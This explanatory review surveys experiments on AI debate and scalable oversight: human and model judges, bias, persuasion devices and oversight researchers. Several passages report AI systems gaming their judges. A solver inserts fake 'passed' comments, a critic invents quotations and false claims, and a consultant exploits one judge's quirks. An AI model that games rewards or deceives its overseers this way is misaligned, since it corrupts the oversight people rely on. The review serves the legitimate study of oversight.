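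In debates, the personas made the model more accurate but did not make it judge more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without them. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time. In consultancies, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. But the safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on a model that predicts human verdicts on debates, and a short description of a person does not seem enough for that.

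### Judges who trust the AI system

Consultants in these experiments are wrong half the time, and judges soon learn to be suspicious. But a person supervising a real AI system usually knows that it is right more often than not. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges in that position, focusing on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, and automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct.

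Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had answered exam questions much better with a chat assistant than either could alone. Conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant instead of 5.6, and participants were right most often when they didn't consult the assistant at all. This counts against the explanation that people had learned to question the assistant cleverly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

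A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. The exam has four options per question, and people alone were right 57.2% of the time. If they either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the remaining 57% correctly. If they instead used the assistant's answers for that 57%, and the assistant is also right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured.

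The match doesn't prove that participants behaved this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern in the transcripts. The strategy also can't explain the gain on the story questions, where participants hadn't had time to read the text and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. But if people did rely on it for the exam questions, the result is weak evidence about supervising stronger systems, because once the assistant knows everything the person knows, the strategy only reproduces the assistant's own accuracy.

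In an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment designed so that participants would know little about the topics beforehand. They gave 192 participants two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four questions, of which GPT-3.5 had answered three correctly and one wrongly when asked directly. Participants chatted with the model before giving their final answer, and half of them first read two arguments it had written, one for each possible answer.

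Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The arguments made people defer less to the model. Without them, participants multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about five, which would raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 83%. With them, the factor was about three, which would raise it from 50% to 74%. On the questions the model had got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

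Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

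The experiment is also relevant to the search for superjudges. Participants took tests of numeracy and syllogisms and a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with syllogisms, but no detectable relation to the reflection test. Numeracy therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in accuracy. However, each participant answered only four questions, so it is hard to tell whether those who did well were skilled or lucky.

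### Twenty minutes of research

These participants had spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. The freelancers gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

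Half of the participants also received a list of six points to check, written by GPT-4 to help them evaluate its own answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so it didn't help. In the first of two waves of recruits, the list was associated with slightly worse results. Together, the participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, but they were only about as accurate as someone who had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

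Experts in each subject later looked at the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Every list included at least one point that could have helped a layperson find the mistake, but on average only 39% of the points were useful for this. A participant who worked through the list could easily spend the 20 minutes confirming things that were true but irrelevant.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose more overall when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model, so they concluded it must be correct. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

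That reasoning is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 83%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 27%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 60%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so the way they searched or interpreted what they found was misleading them.

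It is harder to say whether that was confirmation bias, as Recchia and colleagues conclude. People may have searched mainly for supporting evidence, or they may have read the right pages without understanding them. The result also depends on 12 questions, some of which may have been unusually misleading. The experiment did not include a debate, in which an opponent would have looked for the contradiction for the judge.

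The accuracy of GPT-4 alone is a high standard that most debate experiments aren't designed to meet. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a scalable oversight method had beaten an open consultant, which is a consultant that argues for the answer it prefers. By the same standard, the 70.1% accuracy of the COVID-19 debates would be an improvement only over an AI system that is right less often than that.

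### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University studied whether a debater can gain an advantage through presentation alone in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). They registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result later.

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, two language models with access to the whole story argued in front of a judge who hadn't read it. One accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The debaters took turns setting the scene, arguing their case and rebutting the other side's, and they were not allowed to invent facts.

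Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit one of four weaknesses:

- **Anchoring** uses information given early in the debate to colour what comes later.
- **Jargon** replaces plain words with technical or legal ones.
- **Fallacies** include straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- **Padding** makes the case longer.

For each device, they wrote versions in which the honest side used it and versions in which the dishonest side did. If only the dishonest side had used fallacies, a fall in accuracy could have meant either that the fallacies persuaded judges or that they confused judges into guessing. Guessing would move verdicts towards an even split whichever side used the device, while persuasion would move them towards the side that used it. Comparing the two versions therefore separates a device's persuasive effect from the correctness of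 the side using it.

Each of the 369 judges read one debate. They chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker used a device, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of this difference is the average advantage of using a device, estimated at 8.6 percentage points in the full analysis (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Device | Shift towards the side using it |
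|---|---|
| Padding | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | 9.2 |
| Jargon | 7.2 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 |
| All four together | 8.6 |

None of the four is statistically significant alone, because only about a fifth of the judges saw each one. The differences between them are also well within the margin of error. The padding result is hard to interpret too, because the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason, and judges who preferred them may have been responding partly to evidence.

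A shift of 8.6 points could determine whether a debater learns to be honest or to lie. If the honest side would otherwise win 55% of debates, a liar who uses such a device lowers that to about 46%, and lying becomes the better strategy. However, honest debaters in this experiment also gained from using the same device. If an AI system trained against a copy of itself, both would presumably learn to use it. The advantages might then cancel out, or the jargon might make the evidence harder for the judge to see. The experiment included no debates in which both sides used a device.

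More importantly for debate, the opponent never got to answer the trick. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's turns unchanged from the original debate, which made the comparison cleaner. But it meant that when one side introduced a false dilemma, the rebuttal had been written for an argument without it. The experiment shows that judges don't reliably discount these devices by themselves, but it doesn't test the hope behind debate, which is that an opponent will point them out.

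The choice of material also affects the size of the result. Six language models judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers used a version only if it moved at least one model towards the side using the device and moved none away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6-point result therefore comes from devices selected to work on models, and ordinary jargon might have a smaller effect. The models in this study used the devices because they were instructed to. A debater trained against people might have a larger effect, because it would keep whatever worked on them.

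Judges were also correct 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of any device, but speaking order may not be the cause, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where it spoke first were easier, the same gap would appear even if judges had no preference for the first speaker. Testing each story in both orders would show whether speaking order matters.

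Together the two figures mean that judges picked the culprit only about half the time, no better than chance. The wrong suspects were chosen to be tempting, and no comparison group judged without a debate, so this doesn't show that debate was useless. It does mean that the tricks were tested on people who were struggling to decide, which is when presentation is likely to matter most.

After giving their verdict, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% of those asked to identify the biased side got it right. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. Noticing the bias may have helped them resist it, but having just voted against a debater may also have made them readier to call that debater biased. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest,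 but it is unclear what to make of this for the same reason. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, as some checklists for courtroom judges do, but they haven't tested this.

### When a second voice helps

In both the COVID-19 and the law-and-surgery experiments, hearing both sides helped mainly when a single adviser would have been wrong. In the first, debate stopped a misleading consultant from talking judges out of correct answers. In the second, arguments for both answers made little difference overall but helped on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with model judges, but hearing both sides also made those judges less accurate when the adviser was right.

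For safety, a judge's accuracy on the questions the AI system gets wrong matters more than average accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time, a judge will find it hard to do better by listening to an opponent, and a judge who sometimes sides with the opponent will lower the average. Developers want oversight for the other 5%, especially if the system is wrong there on purpose. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can hide a benefit or a failure in those cases.

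None of the experiments used debaters trained on human verdicts. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on emotional appeals, so the judges faced fairly mild persuasion. Training may change that. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to hurried readers, though nobody had told the model to mislead them. A debater rewarded for winning would have a similar incentive to find the devices that Liu and colleagues produced through instructions, and others that nobody has listed.

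The results about COVID-19 and about detective stories can both hold, because they come from different comparisons. Debate improved judgement about COVID-19 compared with a single adviser, while the detective-story result showed that debate is open to manipulation by comparing debates with and without a trick. Jargon may give an advantage of about 7 points in a debate and much more in a consultancy, where nobody has a reason to object to it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same trick to a consultant and to a debater, and let the debater's opponent reply.

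## Language models in place of human judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and since 2024 most researchers who study debate have not used them. Khan and colleagues used both people and language models as judges, but in most later experiments a weaker language model judges debates between stronger ones. The gap in ability between the models represents the gap between people and future AI systems. The studies of COVID-19 claims and detective stories are among the exceptions.

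In 2019, Irving and Askell argued for involving psychologists because the judge would be a person. If a model is a valid substitute for a human judge, researchers can test debate without recruiting anybody, and much of the case for social scientists disappears.

### The case for model judges

Kenton and colleagues used model judges to save money and time in their 2024 study, which required about 5 million calls to language models. Carro and colleagues, who studied both human and model judges in 2026, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Their participants earned about £10 to £20 an hour. If each decision took ten minutes, 75,000 human decisions would take 12,500 hours and cost nearly £190,000 at £15 an hour.

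Models also allow comparisons that are impossible with people. A person who has already read a debate can't judge it afresh, so human experiments have to compare different people or different debates. A researcher can show a model the same debate as often as necessary and change one thing each time. Carro and colleagues, for example, built pairs of model juries that were identical except for the belief assigned to one member.

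Training a debater takes even more verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues trained models to debate in 2026, they asked the judge for eight verdicts on every solution and used the average as the reward, and a team of people could hardly have supplied that many.

The last argument is that models may be the actual judges in practice, rather than stand-ins for people. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, developers already rely substantially on ratings from people, models or both when they train systems on work that a program can't check. Kenton and colleagues think AI feedback could become the dominant method for such work, with each generation of models judging the next. Experiments with model judges would then test the method developers actually use. But somebody would still have to establish that the models' verdicts are good, and questions of value have no answer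 key to compare them with.

### Nine tasks and four judges

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read, as in the human story experiments. Five tested mathematics, logic, science or general knowledge and gave the judge the same information as the debaters, and one used images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and four models of differing strength each served as the judge.

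Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on all the tasks. Compared with a judge who simply answered the question, the results depended on whether there was a hidden text. Where there was, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all four did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

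| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. So debate worked well for giving the judge evidence it couldn't see, but it helped little when the judge was merely less able than the debaters, which is the case that matters most for supervising advanced AI.

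This result could be due to debate itself or to these particular judges. Kenton and colleagues suspected the judges, because developers train language models mainly to answer questions and seldom to weigh two sides of an argument. Asking the judges to reason in writing before the verdict made them less accurate or changed nothing, perhaps because they then ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues recommended training models to judge debates and repeating the study with people. For them, a key uncertainty was whether people could follow and judge the arguments of a superhuman AI system.

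A judge's accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagined a judge who believes whatever the AI system says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The imagined judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate on those problems while providing no oversight.

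They proposed measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 80% after hearing a case for it, and gives the false answer 60% after hearing a case for that. The advantage of honesty is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. In a test with 100 questions and one small model as judge, debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any other method they tried. Consultancy did worse than having the judge decide without hearing any arguments.

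### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solves a programming or logic problem. A critic then decides whether the solution is right and argues for that verdict, and a weaker model that can see the problem and the solution acts as judge. In the comparison condition, there is no critic and the first model defends its solution. No model has to defend an assigned answer, so this baseline is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy.

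Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 41%. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Solver and critic → judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution: without critic → with critic |
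|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. The gain on the third pairing fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but was still clear.

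The two conditions always occurred together, so five pairings can't show which of them matters, or whether both merely reflect more capable models. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is the kind of benefit developers want.

The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. This gives little support to the idea that truth emerges from a long exchange, although rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't include. The experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to a critic. A human judge might check the objection, or might lose confidence in any solution that somebody has attacked.

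### Training debaters against a model judge

The experiments described so far used models that had not been trained to debate. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model with 8 billion parameters to win debates about the QuALITY stories. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then shifted the model towards the speech that had worked better, as measured by the judge's confidence at the end.

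Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. At first it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. They corrected this by training it on the human verdicts from two earlier experiments, one by Michael and colleagues and the other by Khan and colleagues.

During training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. A consultant trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and by the end of training 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from its first.

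Arnesen and colleagues then tried the same speeches on GPT-4o, which had not been trained to judge. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about which versions of the debater were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultant had apparently learned to exploit one judge's peculiarities. Showing the speeches to people would have been a harder test of whether the debater had learned something more general.

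Kenton and colleagues extended this work in August 2026 with a stronger model and harder material. They trained a solver on competition-style mathematics problems, and its reward came from a weaker judge model that never saw the answer key. Without an opponent, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments that imitated the judge, such as a statement that the solution had passed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

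Adding a critic, which the judge rewarded for showing that the solution was wrong, largely prevented this. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues trained the solver directly on the right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On problems without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

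The success depended on keeping the critic's statements short. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

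Even with a limit, the critic's behavior depended on what the judge would accept. Kenton and colleagues had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it got no reward for agreeing. When the judge could no longer reason privately, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in capitals. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge, whereas a rebuttal had not helped in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

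A separate test used the answer key to reward the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic learned this only slowly, though it quickly became good at classifying solutions when its own verdict was scored instead. It could recognise errors that it couldn't convince this judge of. A person might have been easier or harder to convince, and nothing suggests that 150 words is the right limit for people.

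### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested replacing human judges with models most directly, by giving people and models the same kind of debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, one statement was that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public machine to perform a billion billion calculations per second in 2022, and the other gave a much lower speed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

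The headline result, a rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of the 507 people. Of those 92, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. Because they started below 50%, guessing again would have raised their accuracy by several points, and 92 people guessing blindly would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The changes of mind are better evidence than the final score, since debate corrected 19 people and misled only 4.

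Two other groups read the same kind of debate alone before discussing it with others. Adding their first two answers gives a sample of 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After reading the debate, 58 of the 167 people who had been wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, while 25 of the 157 who had been right (16%) switched to a wrong one. The gain of about 10 points is smaller than the headline figure but much less likely to be due to chance. In a separate group of 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while confidence rose sharply.

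The models, judging without any assigned beliefs, had a very different starting point:

| Judge | Accuracy before → after debate |
|---|---|
| People (324) | 48.5% → 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's collapse are statistically significant. The facts were probably in most of the models' training data, so debate could add little and might move them away from correct answers. Their final verdicts were still mostly better than people's. A model may therefore judge these questions better than people do but still be a poor guide to how debate affects someone who doesn't know the answer.

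Carro and colleagues tried to remove this head start by instructing models to hold a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. This lowered initial accuracy to about 4–17% in the commercial models they report separately. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who really held the false belief, but there were only 45 of them, so the rise could be due to chance.

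The models' changes are hard to interpret because the models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its answer might have judged the arguments weak, or it might have been playing its assigned role well. The same problem applies to the persona judges that Rahman and colleagues built to imitate individual participants.

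Some of the commercial models may also have been nearly as capable as the debaters. Carro and colleagues had no specialist check their statements, and the questions required knowledge rather than long reasoning. So the contrast between people and models could reflect differences in prior knowledge more than in how they weigh arguments. In the story experiments of Khan and colleagues, where the models couldn't answer from prior knowledge, debate helped both people and models.

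### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested how judges should work together, one of the questions Irving and Askell raised in 2019. Majority votes of three people were right 43.1% of the time before debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. But the people in each group did not judge together, because Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had happened to read the same debate.

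Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. If individuals are right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 58.6%. With 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the sample is too small to show whether the mistakes were independent or shared.

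Discussing the debate with other people didn't make participants more accurate. Small groups talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. When people instead discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Discussion had clearer effects among the models, and some were harmful. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, but Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which helped. Increasing a panel from three members to seven did not reliably change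 its final accuracy.

### Errors that models share

A jury of models gains little because its members tend to be wrong about the same things. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this by having the same model compare pairs of answers repeatedly, with some randomness in its replies and no debates. On a deliberately tricky set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another.

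Under the correction for grouped observations, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry only as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95), or 1.04, independent votes. Even with a correlation of 0.68, they carry only as much as 1.3 independent votes. In practice, going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that combined different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

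Yang and colleagues found known biases in every judge model they tested, though the stronger models were less biased. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest model's verdicts and 14.7% of the verdicts from one of the strongest. A debater trained over thousands of games against a single judge model could learn to exploit such a bias. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders to cancel out the order bias, but researchers can correct only for biases they know about.

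Models can also rank texts much as people do but give them different scores. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some models agreed with individual human raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another, and the larger models generally ranked the speeches in a similar order to people. But strong models gave lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by older programs. One large model gave speeches by GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average, while scoring speeches by human experts about the same as people did.

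Such a model may be good enough for experiments that only require predicting which of two speeches people would prefer. But if the reward is the model's score, training on it would penalize some speeches much more than training on people's scores would. The ratings also measure how good a speech is, not whether its conclusion is true, and each speech presented only one side. Close agreement on this task therefore doesn't show that the same lies would deceive both models and people.

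### What a model judge can settle

Model judges are well suited to questions about the rules and the training process. Researchers can use them to test whether an opponent slows down cheating, whether one side comes to dominate the game, and whether an extra reply makes up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues had to run the training to find out that unlimited critiques ruin it, and they could hardly have done that with people. If a developer plans to use the same model as the judge, the results apply directly, at least to the kind of task tested.

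Experiments with model judges can't answer questions about people, such as how often a person accepts a false claim, which rhetorical tricks work on people, or whether a week of training would make someone a better judge. Most of Irving and Askell's seven questions are of this kind. Simulating people doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher would first need human data to know whether the simulation was accurate.

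A failure with a model judge is ambiguous. When a debater wins by writing more, the rules may have a flaw that would mislead any judge, or that particular model may have a weakness. Successes are ambiguous in the same way. In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, a consultant's skill at persuading one model carried over only partly to another. Researchers can separate the two explanations by having people judge the same transcripts.

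Researchers could use model judges to screen designs and human judges to test the ones that remain. For example, a team could try a hundred versions of debate with model judges, then test the best two with people. Comparing two versions can take several hundred human judgements, and the team would need to collect them only once instead of for every comparison. The risk is that the models would screen out versions that work with people. A format that let judges talk before voting, for instance, might fail with three copies of one model but still work with three people who know different things.

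## Where the social scientists ended up working

Testing how well people judge an AI system's arguments takes researchers who know how to run experiments on people, and in 2019 OpenAI said it would hire social scientists to do this. Over the next seven years, psychologists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists joined AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, but few studied that question. Most worked on questions such as what people want from AI systems, how AI affects society or what character a model should have.

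Employers seldom announce who they hired, so most of the evidence comes from personal websites, author lists, talks and job advertisements. These sources are better evidence of what people worked on than of why they were hired.

### OpenAI

There seems to be no public record of who filled the posts that OpenAI advertised in 2019, or whether anyone did. The closest match is Long Ouyang, the only one of the four main researchers on the debate team in the second half of that year who may have been the kind of specialist OpenAI had asked for. Stanford CoCoLab, a research group that builds computational models of human thought, lists him as a former graduate student and postdoctoral researcher. Of the other three, Irving and Christiano were computer scientists. Barnes had come from DeepMind, where she was research assistant to the chief scientist, according to the podcast host Filan (2021).

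Ouyang had worked on a problem important to that call, how to choose an informative experiment. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) described software that makes the choice automatically. Suppose a psychologist wants to know how people predict coin flips. One theory holds that they assume every coin is fair, and another that they learn a coin's bias from the flips they have seen. After two heads and two tails, both theories predict that half of the participants will bet on heads, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. After four heads in a row, the first theory still predicts half, but the second predicts five in six. With 20 participants, that means about 10 bets on heads under the first theory and about 17 under the second.

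The software calculates how far each possible experiment should shift a researcher's beliefs, on average, and picks the one with the largest expected shift. Ouyang and colleagues checked it by running all 16 sequences of four flips on 351 people. An experiment's predicted value correlated at 0.857 or higher with how much its results actually revealed. They also applied the method to a classic experiment on how people learn categories, and found an alternative that should have been about 2.5 times as informative.

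The debate team soon had little use for such methods, because it gave up statistical comparisons so it could change its rules faster. When it recruited outsiders, it wanted participants. An advertisement by Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play dishonest debaters, but it didn't ask for experience designing experiments. It offered honest debaters $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

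By 2022 Ouyang was the first author of the paper that used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Its 20 authors also included Askell, Christiano and Katarina Slama. Slama's training was similar to Ouyang's. She had a degree in psychology and a doctorate in neuroscience, for which she studied attention using recordings of brain activity from inside people's skulls. She later learned deep learning in OpenAI's Scholars programme.

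The 2022 paper relied on a simpler kind of human judgement than debate requires, because the contractors ranked answers without first hearing anyone argue for or against them. Selecting and instructing the contractors was work that Irving and Askell had expected social scientists to do, but the paper did not test whether the contractors could resist a misleading argument.

Slama's later career is harder to trace. *Katarina Slama*, an entry in the unofficial directory LLMpeople, lists her as having worked on model behaviour at OpenAI and then moved to the UK AI Security Institute as a research scientist. It doesn't give her research topic there.

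OpenAI has since employed other people with a background in studying the mind. *Akshay Jagadeesh*, a profile from the AI safety research training programme MATS, describes a neuroscientist who now evaluates what OpenAI's models can do and tend to do, and works on methods for training them. James Donovan, who previously supported neuroscience research, leads OpenAI's work on how AI use affects learning and the thinking behind it, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *James Donovan*. Both jobs require careful measurement, but neither profile mentions people judging AI arguments.

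The rest of the debate team left. Barnes co-founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) introduces her as its head of research. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on evaluating AI models. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Of the three, only Irving went on to recruit cognitive scientists for scalable oversight research.

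### Google DeepMind

Irving moved to DeepMind to lead its Scalable Alignment Team. In May 2022, DeepMind in effect repeated the 2019 call by advertising a research post in cognitive science alongside the usual ones in machine learning and engineering. Applicants needed a record of research in cognitive science but did not need experience in machine learning. The person hired would design and lead "standalone human-only experiments to probe uncertainty", or the human side of experiments that combined people and machines.

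The team planned to have AI systems criticise their own answers, for example through debate, and to help people supervise those systems. The cognitive scientist's job was therefore part of the main research plan, though DeepMind doesn't appear to have said publicly who got it.

Sophie Bridgers's known work best fits the description. She has a doctorate in psychology and, according to the MIT Early Childhood Cognition Lab's *Sophie Bridgers*, studied how people cooperate and how they deliberately subvert cooperation. Some of that research concerned loopholes, such as when a child told to get everything off the floor piles the toys on the bed. By July 2024 she was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety and alignment team.

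Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, described experiments in which human raters fact-check a model's answer with help from an AI assistant that searches the web and writes a report. Her team compares the raters' accuracy with and without the assistant. The raters are weaker fact-checkers than the assistant, and the assistant is weaker than human experts, so the team can use the experts' verdicts to score the raters and the assistant.

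The main difficulty was trust, because an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose an assistant is right in 80% of cases, and raters working alone are right 70% of the time, both in those cases and in the rest. With its help, they are right 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 80% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%), but it falls by 30 points in the cases where the assistant is wrong. Bridgers called this over-trust. The errors raters still make in 10% of the cases where the assistant is right are a sign of under-trust.

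Her team was trying different ways of presenting the report, such as leaving out the assistant's verdict or giving the arguments for opposing verdicts, as in a debate. She had no results to share at the time, but this is the closest work to the 2019 programme at any of the large companies, because a psychologist on a safety team was testing which kind of AI help makes people better judges.

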